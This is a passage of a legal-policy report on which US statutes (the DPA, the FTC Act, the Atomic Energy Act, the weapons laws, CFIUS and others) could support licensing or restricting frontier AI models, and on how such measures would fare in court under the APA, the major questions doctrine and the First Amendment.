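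If the Pentagon wanted the existing model without Anthropic's contractual limits, it could argue that the weights and capabilities were the same and only the terms of sale had changed. Commerce's regulations let a company reject a rated order when the buyer won't accept its regular terms, but the department can direct otherwise. The government could also cite the President's power to allocate services on conditions he sets. Anthropic could reply that its limits are part of the service and that it offers nobody Claude without them. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language slightly favors the government.

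Retraining Claude to remove its safeguards would be a bigger step, because the result would look like a new product. The regulations normally let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would need to say clearly that a company must make something it doesn't ordinarily make. The government's best textual argument is that the act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item.

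Rozenshtein compares this demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A federal magistrate judge in New York refused one request because Congress had not given the government that authority. The FBI relied on a general statute about court orders, whereas Title I expressly lets the President compel some work, so the Pentagon would have begun with a stronger legal argument.

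Lawfare reported that by that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat and turned to the supply chain designation and the ban on federal use instead. As a result, no court decided what Title I requires of an AI developer. Senator Elizabeth Warren had accused the administration of turning the act into a tool "to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

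Although Hegseth wanted fewer limits on a model, the same legal argument could support a licensing regime that imposes more. If the President can allocate access to Claude on his own conditions, one condition might be that Anthropic serves only approved customers until it fixes a weakness. A court would probably resist letting a President control access to an entire technology this way, especially under the major questions doctrine.

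### Unfair releases under the FTC Act

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". It needs no foreign customer or declared emergency, so it covers ordinary domestic sales. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
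- Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

Suppose a developer releases a model that can break into bank accounts, and the developer's own tests show that the safeguards fail easily. The likely thefts would be a substantial injury. The victims couldn't avoid them, because most would never have used the model. Since likely harm is enough, the FTC could sue before any theft occurred and ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction.

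The developer could reasonably reply that criminals would cause the thefts, and that the same model might help millions of people write software or find flaws before attackers do. The FTC can sometimes hold a company responsible for giving others the means to deceive consumers, but a court would still have to weigh the benefits of a general-purpose model against its dangers, which is much harder than doing so for a company's failure to protect customers' passwords.

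The FTC's closest precedent is its many years of lawsuits against companies whose poor security exposed customers' passwords and other personal data. The FTC argued that section 5 required reasonable protection. Most of the companies settled, typically agreeing to adopt specified security practices and to let outsiders audit them.

The commission has also made companies delete models. In 2021, the photo storage company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had developed using customers' photos without proper consent. Deletion is a severe remedy for a developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. But these cases concerned illegally obtained data, so they don't show that the FTC can order a company to delete a lawfully trained model because it is dangerous.

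An FTC settlement over a frontier model could work much like a license for the developer bound by it. The FTC could require the developer to test each new model, correct serious weaknesses and have an outside assessor confirm the work before release. Commission orders often last 20 years, and a company that breaks one can owe more than $50,000 for each violation.

Its competitors would have no such duty. The FTC would need a separate case against each, and any of them could refuse to settle. An order also has to be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain a reasonable security program, because the order didn't specify what the laboratory had to do. An order to use "reasonable" AI safeguards would have the same defect.

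The commission's attitude has also changed. In 2024 it accused Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, of giving customers the means to produce fake reviews. In December 2025, after the administration told it to review past cases that might burden AI innovation, it found the complaint inadequate and set aside its order against the company. It would now have trouble explaining why a model's potential for misuse is enough to block its release.

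A deception case would be simpler. The FTC would have to show that a claim or omission was material and likely to mislead reasonable consumers. If a signatory of the White House Accord advertised that an outside auditor had checked its controls when no auditor had, the FTC would not need to decide how safe the model was. But the FTC could not use deception law to stop a developer that had promised nothing from releasing a model.

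Section 5 is less suited to weapons risks. Bullock and colleagues cite commentators who call it an "awkward tool" for national security dangers, which the FTC hasn't traditionally handled.

### Nuclear secrets a model might work out

The Atomic Energy Act controls "Restricted Data", which includes all data on the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons" unless the government has declassified it. Information can qualify even if a private person worked it out without seeing a government secret. A capable model might produce such information by combining public papers on physics and engineering.

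Bullock and colleagues outline how the Energy Department could build a licensing system on its existing rules for access to Restricted Data. The department would issue regulations declaring that models failing certain safety criteria are likely to be able to produce such data. Developers of those models would then need permits under the existing rules. If a developer went ahead without a permit, the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction.

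The first problem is treating ability as possession, since a model that could work out a weapon design doesn't necessarily contain one. The government doesn't require permits from physics graduates who might be able to do the same. The existing permits also cover Restricted Data for civil uses of atomic energy, so the department would need to rewrite the permit rules for models with weapons knowledge.

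The act's ban on disclosure poses another problem. It covers someone who has reason to believe a recipient will use the data "to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to any foreign nation", but before release a developer may know only that some unknown customer might do so. The closest precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which the government temporarily blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. An order against a model would raise similar free speech questions.

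The government would have a stronger case if cleared testers had already obtained a weapon design from the model. It could then identify the dangerous answers and seek an order to withhold the model until the developer could block those answers. This approach would still cover only nuclear dangers.

### Injunctions under the biological and chemical weapons laws

The biological weapons statute makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to "knowingly" assist a foreign state or organization in doing so. The chemical weapons statute's ban on assistance is broader, covering help to "any person", "in any way". The government can sue for an injunction under either statute without first winning a criminal conviction. Under the chemical statute, it can also enjoin "preparation" for a violation.

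If a developer's tests show that its model substantially helps novices make a nerve agent, a prosecutor could argue that publishing the model is knowing assistance. A judge could stop the release within days if the government persuaded her that the argument was likely to succeed. A series of such lawsuits could create something like a license for the most dangerous models, since developers would want the government's assurance before publishing.

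Most cases so far involve someone who had, or supposedly had, a toxin, a chemical weapon or the means to deliver one. Bullock and colleagues found no precedent for enjoining a technology with ordinary uses on the grounds that a third party might use it to make a weapon. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court also declined to apply the chemical weapons statute to a woman who put irritating chemicals on a rival's door handle and mailbox, because it didn't want to stretch a law about chemical warfare to cover an ordinary assault.

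Knowledge is the hardest element to prove, because a test can show a developer what its model can do but not who will ask it for help. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies did not knowingly aid an Islamic State attack merely by knowing that the group's supporters used their platforms. That case concerned a terrorism statute, but a developer would cite it to argue that general awareness of misuse isn't enough.

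Officials could strengthen their case by showing the developer that a particular account belonged to a group building a chemical weapon. If the developer kept answering the group's questions, it could hardly deny knowledge. The natural remedy, however, would be to close that account. To stop all access, officials would need evidence that the developer couldn't separate the group from other users. Publishing the model openly would make that separation impossible.

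BIS's regulatory program for chemical weapons covers the production and import of restricted chemicals, not tools that might help someone make them. A permanent licensing system for models would therefore need new rules as well as a new reading of the statutes.

### The select agent program

After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress expanded federal control of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories that hold listed agents must register, and must get authorization before transferring an agent to another laboratory. Under 42 U.S.C. § 262a(b), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) must establish and enforce "safeguard and security measures to prevent access" to these agents for terrorism or other crimes.

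A broad reading of those words could cover a model that helps a terrorist make a listed virus, because making the virus is a way of getting access to it. A journal article that Bullock and colleagues cite uses similar reasoning to argue that HHS can require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The argument for regulating a language model depends on one more step, because the model supplies only information, while a synthesis company ships material that a customer could turn into a pathogen.

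HHS has taken a much narrower view. Its rules under this clause deal with transfers of listed agents between institutions, which matches the clause's heading, "Regulation of transfers of listed agents and toxins". Bullock and colleagues expect that courts would reject an AI licensing regime based only on this provision. They think HHS might be able to oversee specialized models for drug discovery or gene editing, but not frontier models in general.

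### Closing computers in an emergency

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 was written for radio. After proclaiming a war or national emergency, the President can shut down a radio station or certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz. Computer processors operate at frequencies within that range and emit some stray radiation, so the clause could conceivably cover the machines in a data center.

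But the device must be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added this language in 1951, when it feared that enemy bombers could follow radio signals to American cities. The statute describes a device whose radiation guides the traveler, and a server's emissions are too faint for a pilot to follow to a city. A government lawyer would have to argue instead that a data center qualifies because its models can give people directions, even though that help doesn't come from the data center's radiation.

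President Roosevelt used an earlier version of section 606 in December 1941 to authorize a federal board to close radio stations. No President appears to have used the current device clause. Section 606(d) lets the President close facilities for wire communication, but only after he proclaims a state or threat of war. It fits the cables and switches that carry internet traffic better than it fits the processors that train a model.

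### Foreign investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), led by the Treasury, reviews foreign acquisitions that may threaten national security. In 2018, Congress extended its powers to some minority investments in companies that make critical technology, such as investments that give the investor a board seat or access to technical secrets. The committee can approve a deal with conditions, and the President can block the deal or make the investor sell.

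Presidents use this licensing power. Bullock and colleagues counted six transactions blocked between 2012 and mid-2024, all involving Chinese buyers. Three of the target companies made semiconductors or equipment for producing them. The statute is part of the DPA, but the Congressional Research Service lists it among the provisions that don't expire with the rest of the act.

However, the committee licenses investors, not models, so its conditions have to address a risk created by the foreign investment. If a Gulf state's fund bought a board seat at an American developer, CFIUS could require the developer to withhold model weights and test results from the fund's representative. It would struggle to justify requiring the developer to get approval before selling a model to Americans, because any danger from those sales would exist without the fund's money. A developer can also avoid the review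 by raising money from American investors.

### Ranking the powers

The table starts with the power that has the widest plausible reach. "Legal risk" means the risk that a court would reject using the power to restrict a frontier model. The table omits copyright because private owners, not regulators, decide whether to sue over training data.

| Power | Plausible reach | Speed | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
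| DPA Title I | Chips and data centers, and perhaps access to models | Days for a priority order; probably weeks for an allocation | Low for priority orders; high for allocation as a safety license |
| FTC Act section 5 | Commercial releases, one company at a time | Weeks for a preliminary injunction; often more than a year for a final order | Low for false promises; high for unsafe releases |
| Atomic Energy Act | Models that reveal nuclear weapons data | Days for an emergency court order; a year or more for a permit rule | Moderate to high for proven disclosures; very high for general permits |
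| Biological and chemical weapons statutes | Assistance to identifiable weapon makers | Days or weeks for an injunction | Moderate for a known user; very high for a general release |
| Select agent program | Perhaps specialized biological models | A year or more for a new rule | Very high |
| Communications Act section 606(c) | Devices in a declared emergency, with little clear application to data centers | Hours or days after a proclamation | Very high |
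| Foreign investment review | Foreign investors in developers, not models | Usually up to about 105 days, including a presidential decision | Low for investors; very high for conditions on unrelated releases |

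## Defending the regime in court: statutory authority and procedure

A developer that objects to a reporting or licensing order can ask a federal judge to block it. The judge would normally decide four questions in order: whether this plaintiff can sue, whether the court may review this kind of decision, whether Congress authorized the order, and whether the agency followed the required procedure. A plaintiff who fails on either of the first two loses even if the order is illegal.

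### Who can sue, and where

The developer that receives an order is in the best position to challenge it in court. It has standing because obeying costs it money and a court can remove that cost by canceling the order. It usually doesn't have to break the rule before suing. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court let drug companies challenge a labeling rule before anyone enforced it, because they had to choose between expensive compliance and serious penalties. Customers have a harder time, as Legion's suit over the Anthropic letter showed.

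The plaintiff must also sue the right defendant in the right court. The President is not an "agency" under the APA, so companies normally sue the officials who carry out his orders. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), two small businesses challenged the President's tariffs in the district court in Washington and won. The Supreme Court ordered their case dismissed because such disputes belong in the Court of International Trade, but it struck down the tariffs in a companion case that five small businesses and 12 states had filed there.

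### Whether the court may review the decision

Under the APA, courts can review most final agency decisions and set aside any that exceed the agency's powers, skip a required procedure or lack a reasonable explanation. Drafts and informal requests aren't final. The government's request that OpenAI delay GPT-5.6 created no legal duty, so OpenAI would have struggled to challenge it in court.

Export controls are the main exception. Section 4821(a) of title 50, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts everything the government does under ECRA from most of the APA. BIS can therefore issue an export rule without notice and comment, and a company can't use the APA to challenge the rule. A company facing a civil penalty still gets a formal hearing.

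In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, called a similar exemption in the previous export statute unnecessary and recommended repealing it. It wanted Congress to structure judicial review so that lawsuits would burden foreign policy as little as possible. Congress still wrote this exemption into the new statute in 2018.

Despite the exclusion, challengers can bring two kinds of claim. They can argue that the government violated the Constitution. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a former CIA employee bring constitutional claims over his dismissal, even though the statute left the decision to the agency's director. They can also argue that an official acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the powers Congress granted.

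Ultra vires claims rarely succeed. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited them to cases in which an agency acts entirely outside its powers and violates a specific statutory prohibition.

Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, challenged the Commerce Department's authority under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) to put it on the Entity List of restricted foreign buyers. Commerce had listed the company because of alleged forced labor. The company argued that Congress had specified who belonged on the list and so had excluded everyone else. According to MLex (2022), the government replied that Congress "nowhere prohibited" listing companies that posed a different threat. The D.C. Circuit (2022) refused to suspend the listing.

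The burden of proof could decide a case about a frontier model. In an ordinary APA case, the agency has to show that Congress granted it the power, whereas in an ultra vires case the company has to show that a statute clearly prohibits what the agency did. A statute written before frontier models existed is unlikely to contain such a prohibition.

A developer could cite the tariff case in response, because the Supreme Court asked only whether IEEPA authorized the tariffs and didn't require the importers to identify a prohibition. The government would answer that IEEPA has no exclusion like ECRA's.

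The exclusion may also limit what a successful plaintiff can win. Under the APA, courts usually cancel an unlawful rule for everyone. Without it, a judge would probably have to issue an injunction, which the Supreme Court limited in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) to protecting the plaintiffs in the case. One developer could therefore win while BIS kept enforcing the same rule against its competitors.

### Youngstown and the end of deference

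If the case goes ahead, the judge has to decide whether Congress granted the power. The usual starting point is Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, which sorts presidential actions into three categories:

- **Congress has authorized the action.** The President has his own powers and everything Congress can give him, so courts are most likely to uphold what he does. A license requirement for shipping advanced chips to China belongs here.
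- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result depends on the circumstances and on whether the Constitution gives the President some power of his own. An order to delay one model during a foreign cyberattack, with no statute behind it, might fall here.
- **Congress has opposed the action, expressly or by implication.** The President can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress can't restrict. Confiscating data centers would come close to this category, since Congress let the DPA's power to requisition property lapse.

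Government lawyers will always try to place an order in the first category, so most of the argument is about what the statute means. Until 2024, the *Chevron* doctrine helped them by requiring courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still give the agency's view some weight. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) lists the factors from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944): how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how well it reasoned, and whether it has been consistent. BIS would do poorly on consistency if it claimed that chatting with a model is an export, because its advisory opinions suggested the opposite for years.

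Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give officials discretion. When it tells an official to do what he considers necessary or appropriate, as it does in section 705 of the DPA, the judge decides the limits of that discretion and whether the official used it reasonably.

*BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney 2025) warns that the decision leaves BIS especially vulnerable, because the agency relies on the broad term "national security" to restrict foreign companies and has kept expanding its meaning. But the Supreme Court based *Loper Bright* largely on section 706 of the APA, and ECRA exempts export controls from that section. Unless courts also interpret statutes independently when deciding ultra vires claims, the decision will affect a reporting rule under the DPA more than an export rule.

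### The major questions doctrine

Judges are even less willing to accept a broad reading of a statute when the stakes are high enough to trigger the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress. The Supreme Court first relied on the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), but it had already used the same reasoning to strike down a national ban on evictions.

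The Supreme Court reviewed several of these cases in its tariff decision. In each one below, the government relied on general words and lost:

| Case | Words in the statute | Power claimed | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021) | Regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | Halt evictions | Nearly $50 billion |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "Safe and healthful working conditions" | Impose a vaccine mandate | 84 million people |
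| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "Best system of emission reduction" | Move the country away from coal power | Billions of dollars in compliance costs |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | "Waive or modify" | Cancel student debt | $430 billion |

The case over the federal eviction ban is the closest warning for anyone who wants to license AI models under an old safety law. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) halted evictions under a 1944 statute that lets officials make rules to stop diseases from spreading. The statute's next sentence gives examples of permitted measures, such as fumigation, pest extermination and destroying contaminated articles. The CDC reasoned that evicted tenants would move in with other people and infect them.

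The Court thought the link between banning evictions and controlling disease was too indirect. Fumigation targets the disease itself, whereas an eviction ban changes the relationship between landlords and tenants in the hope of affecting the disease. The Court also asked what the CDC couldn't do under the agency's reading of the statute, and suggested that this reading would let the CDC order free grocery deliveries to the sick.

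Licensing frontier models under the select agent program would depend on similar reasoning, because officials would have to treat a model's advice about making a virus as access to the virus. The same argument would let them license textbooks, search engines and university courses.

### What the tariff decision changed

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The President had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed duties of at least 10% on imports from every trading partner. He relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the statute.

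All six justices in the majority read "regulate" to mean control by rule or restriction, and held that the power to regulate doesn't include the power to tax. They pointed out that Congress refers to duties when it wants the President to set them, and that no earlier President had found this power in IEEPA.

The Court divided three ways on the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, applied it and rejected any exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough to decide the case. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, wrote in dissent that Congress had clearly authorized the tariffs and that the doctrine shouldn't apply to foreign affairs. No majority has rejected a foreign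 affairs exception, so the government can still argue for one.

The decision does little to weaken the President's power to license foreign transactions. IEEPA expressly lets the President act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise", so the license power doesn't depend on a broad reading of "regulate". The majority also accepted that IEEPA covers foreign actors and domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce. A license for selling model access in Brazil could fit that description if the act's other conditions were met, but a license for training a model in Texas would not.

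Fees would be riskier. If the government charged developers $10 million for each license to raise money, the developers could argue that the fee was a tax. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG, Inc.* (1976), the Court upheld license fees on imported oil, but under a trade statute with broader wording. The majority in the tariff case refused to extend that decision to IEEPA. Kavanaugh worried that Roberts's reasoning might prevent the President from setting import quotas under IEEPA, but the majority said it was not defining the full extent of the power to regulate imports.

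Supporters of licensing may argue that AI is so dangerous that Congress must have wanted the President to have whatever power he needs. Roberts rejected a similar argument about trade: "There is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine." According to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026), he also suggested courts should be skeptical when a President relies on an alleged emergency to take over powers reserved for Congress.

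### How the government could answer

The government's best reply is that Congress granted these powers expressly. ECRA gives the President and the Commerce Secretary power over exports, and section 705 gives the President power to demand reports. Neither power depends on the kind of inference the Court rejected in the eviction case. A long record of use also helps. Kavanaugh cited *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), in which the Court upheld a vaccine requirement for health workers partly because the government already regulated their safety in many ways.

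Government lawyers would also ask for deference on national security. They got it when the D.C. Circuit refused to pause Anthropic's exclusion from defense work. But Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes Judge Lin as writing that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". Judges are more likely to accept officials' assessment of a danger than their claim to a power that Congress didn't mention.

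A third answer is to keep the order narrow. The classic example is *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), in which the Court upheld a ban on selling arms to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war. As Gorsuch notes, Congress had limited the President to one class of goods and required him to find that a ban might help restore peace. An order covering one tested model for 90 days would resemble that ban much more than an industry-wide license would.

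A narrow licensing rule is easier to defend under the major questions doctrine, but it still needs a statute that authorizes it. Under the tariff decision, IEEPA doesn't authorize even a 1% duty on a single product. Likewise, if no statute allows the government to license domestic training, limiting the requirement to three companies won't make it lawful.

### The procedure an agency must follow

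A court can strike down a rule that Congress gave the agency power to issue if the agency used that power improperly. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must respond to the important comments on its proposal and explain its choices. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court said a rule is "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignores an important aspect of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence.

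The threshold would be the vulnerable choice in a frontier model rule. An agency that set it at 10^26 operations would have to explain why it chose that number, how well the number predicts danger, and why the rule leaves out smaller models with the same test results. The explanation could also become outdated before the rule took effect. Mark and Scher expect AI methods to change faster than an agency can write rules.

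A significant rule usually goes through up to 90 days of White House review as a proposal, 30 to 60 days of public comment, and up to 90 more days of review of the final text. That makes 210 to 240 days if each review takes the maximum time, not counting the months the agency spends drafting the rule and answering comments. President Trump revoked the executive order behind BIS's reporting proposal 131 days after the proposal came out. A President can shorten the White House reviews, because another executive order requires them, but he can't waive the APA.

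The APA itself has two useful exceptions. One allows an agency to skip comments for "good cause", when they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Mark and Scher cite a 2004 case in which the D.C. Circuit accepted this reason for aviation security rules that let officials take pilot certificates from people they considered security risks. The agencies had issued those rules more than a year after the September 11 attacks. But courts read the exception narrowly. In 2022, a district judge in Florida struck down the CDC's mask requirement for travelers partly because the agency hadn't justified skipping comments.

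An agency could easily show good cause to skip notice and comment if testers had just found that a model about to be released could hack into banks. The good-cause argument would be weak for a permanent licensing system that officials have discussed since 2023.

The other exception covers military and foreign affairs functions. In March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that all federal efforts to control the movement of goods, services, data and technology across the border are foreign affairs functions. Lawyers interviewed for Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) expected judges to decide that for themselves. Some courts also require evidence that taking public comments would have clearly undesirable international consequences. The exception matters little for BIS's export rules, since ECRA already exempts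 them, and it wouldn't cover a rule about training models in the United States for American customers.

Section 709 of the DPA exempts the act's regulations from the APA's rulemaking requirements but requires publication and at least 30 days for comment. An official can waive these requirements for a temporary rule if "urgent and compelling circumstances" make compliance impracticable. Section 709 doesn't exclude judicial review under the APA, so a developer could still challenge a DPA rule as arbitrary.

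### Three designs in order of their chances

An export rule on model weights has the best chance of surviving a challenge to its authority or procedure. Weights fit ECRA's coverage of software and technology fairly well. If BIS restored a license requirement for sending the weights of the most capable closed models abroad, it could skip notice and comment, and a developer challenging the rule would have to show that it violated a clear statutory prohibition. The most likely candidate is ECRA's statement of policy, which calls for controls only to the extent necessary and after full consideration of their economic effects. A court would probably treat that as guidance to officials rather than a prohibition.

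The export rule ranks first because Congress made it so hard to challenge in court, not because it would be better written or easier to justify than a reporting rule. That advantage would shrink if BIS tried to cover customers who only send questions to a model, since a court might then find no export for BIS to control.

A reporting rule under the DPA is a fairly close second. Section 705 expressly allows reports, and BIS has surveyed industries under it for decades. The economic stakes are also tiny. At $200 an hour, the 5,000 hours a year that BIS estimated for its 2024 proposal would cost companies $1 million. The student debt plan was 430,000 times as large. A court would have trouble calling such a rule a major question just because the reporting companies are important.

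But the reporting rule is open to full APA review, so a developer could challenge the threshold, the explanation and each question separately. The open-ended duty and the questions about biological weapons would be the most likely targets. BIS could limit the damage by giving the duty a fixed term and stating that each group of questions is severable, so that a judge who rejected the biological questions could leave the duty to report training runs in place. No drafting would protect the rule if the act had expired and a court decided that section 705 had expired with it.

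A general license to train is by far the least likely measure to survive in court. It would require every developer to get approval before a large domestic training run, and no existing statute mentions such a power. IEEPA applies only when there is a foreign interest, and ECRA only when there is an export or a foreign person. That leaves Title I of the DPA, which Mark and Scher consider a tool for increasing supplies rather than restricting technology. They add that model weights can hardly be scarce materials, because anyone who has them can copy them.

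The major questions doctrine would fully apply. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, according to Mark and Scher, and no President has used Title I to decide who may develop a technology. The government couldn't count on the tariff dissenters, Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito. They wanted to exempt foreign affairs from the doctrine, but all three joined the majority in *West Virginia v. EPA*, which concerned domestic power plants. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson might be more receptive, since they have criticized the doctrine and, as Gorsuch points out, have read broad domestic statutes generously, but they would still have to find the power in Title I's text.

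The government could improve its odds in court by waiting for a real shortage of advanced chips, making the findings that Title I requires, and allocating new supplies to approved developers for a few months. A court might uphold that allocation order, but only while the shortage lasted.

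## Defending the regime in court: free speech and due process

An order can violate the Constitution even if Congress authorized it and the agency followed every required step. A developer could argue that requiring a license to release a model restricts its speech, that a duty to report forces it to speak, or that the government deprived it of property without a fair hearing. These claims matter most for an export rule on model weights, because the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) blocks most other lawsuits against such a rule.

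### The encryption cases of the 1990s

In the 1990s, the government required a license to export encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. Officials feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug traffickers would use it to hide from American intelligence agencies. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a license to export the program, his academic paper about it, or his English instructions for writing it. He sued in 1995.

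The Commerce Department took over the controls in 1996 and added them to the EAR. Under its rules, posting encryption code on the internet was an export unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it. A printed book containing the same code needed no license, but a floppy disk did. Officials decided case by case whether an export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. A rejected applicant could appeal within the department but not to a court.

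In May 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, Bright and Nelson, 1999). Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that code is different because it can control a computer directly, but she didn't accept that a text loses its protection because it has a function. She held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a government order that forbids speech before it happens, because officials had unlimited discretion, applications could wait indefinitely, and no court could review a refusal.

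Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought most people who receive encryption code want to use it, not discuss it, so the rules mainly regulated a tool. He would have let Bernstein argue only that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work.

The majority called its holding narrow and said that much software surely isn't expressive. Fletcher expressed no opinion on object code, which computers run, because Snuffle didn't involve any. Mark and Scher incorrectly write that the court declined to protect it.

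The opinion is no longer binding. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit agreed in September 1999 to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government then relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein challenged the new rules back in the trial court and lost in 2003 for lack of standing.

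A second case produced a ruling that still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed chapter of his textbook but told him that an electronic copy would need a license if it contained controlled code. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code (Martin 2000). Chief Judge Martin's opinion compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

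Martin added that courts should consider what code does when deciding how far the government may regulate it. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rule would reduce them. He sent the case back because the rules had changed, so he didn't decide whether the license requirement was valid.

On January 14, 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* allowed anyone to export freely available encryption source code without a review, as long as they emailed the agency a copy or the code's internet address by the time of export. The agency estimated that this notice would take five minutes. Companies could export other encryption products to private customers 30 days after submitting them for classification, unless the agency told them otherwise. Restrictions on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained.

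The government replaced licensing with tracking for most open source code. The lawsuits were probably only part of the reason, since the agency also wanted to promote electronic commerce. The change ended both cases before a higher court could decide whether the government may require a license to publish software.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The government once persuaded a judge to block a publication because of its technical information. In 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said all his sources were unclassified. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the technical parts of the article.

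Warren accepted that nobody could use the article to build a bomb in a basement, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. It didn't matter to him that some of the information was already public, because Morland had used skill to find and combine it. His main reason was what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, which the country could correct later, whereas wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war.

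A government lawyer could make the same argument about a model whose weights nobody could take back after publication. But without strong evidence that the danger is likely, the argument would justify blocking almost any publication that someone links to a catastrophe. Warren also relied on a statute that specifically prohibits disclosing nuclear weapons data. He called that statute the most vital difference from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Congress has not passed a similar ban on publishing model weights.

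No higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts that physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator about published sources that revealed the secret, and seven newspapers printed the letter. Another newspaper then published a private citizen's letter disclosing the secret. The government gave up, the appeals court lifted the injunction, and the magazine ran the article that November. Warren's decision is therefore a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, which other judges do not have to follow.

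### Are model weights speech?

No appeals court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment protects an AI model's weights. Lawyers can argue that the weights are expression, instructions to a machine, or a product people use to speak.

**Weights as expression.** The best version of the argument that weights are speech starts with *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court said that creating and sharing information is speech. Researchers publish weights so that others can study them, test claims about them and build on them. Most people can't read the numbers, but that doesn't settle whether weights are speech, since most people can't read a musical score either, to use Martin's example.

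Even experts can't read a model's weights. Mark and Scher point out that nobody discusses a model parameter by parameter, and that researchers still understand little of how the weights produce an answer. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, which engineers write and discuss as text, but not the weights. On that view, the government could restrict a training run more easily than a paper explaining how to do one.

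**Weights as instructions.** The government would argue that it is regulating what a model does, such as breaking into a bank's computers, regardless of the ideas its developer wants to share. Its best precedent is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). The Second Circuit upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting a program for copying DVDs, because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock them. But the court also held that the First Amendment protects code that can convey information to people, even if it also makes a computer do something. A developer would therefore have to show that researchers can learn something from its weights. If it succeeded, the government would still have to justify its rule, though under a less demanding test.

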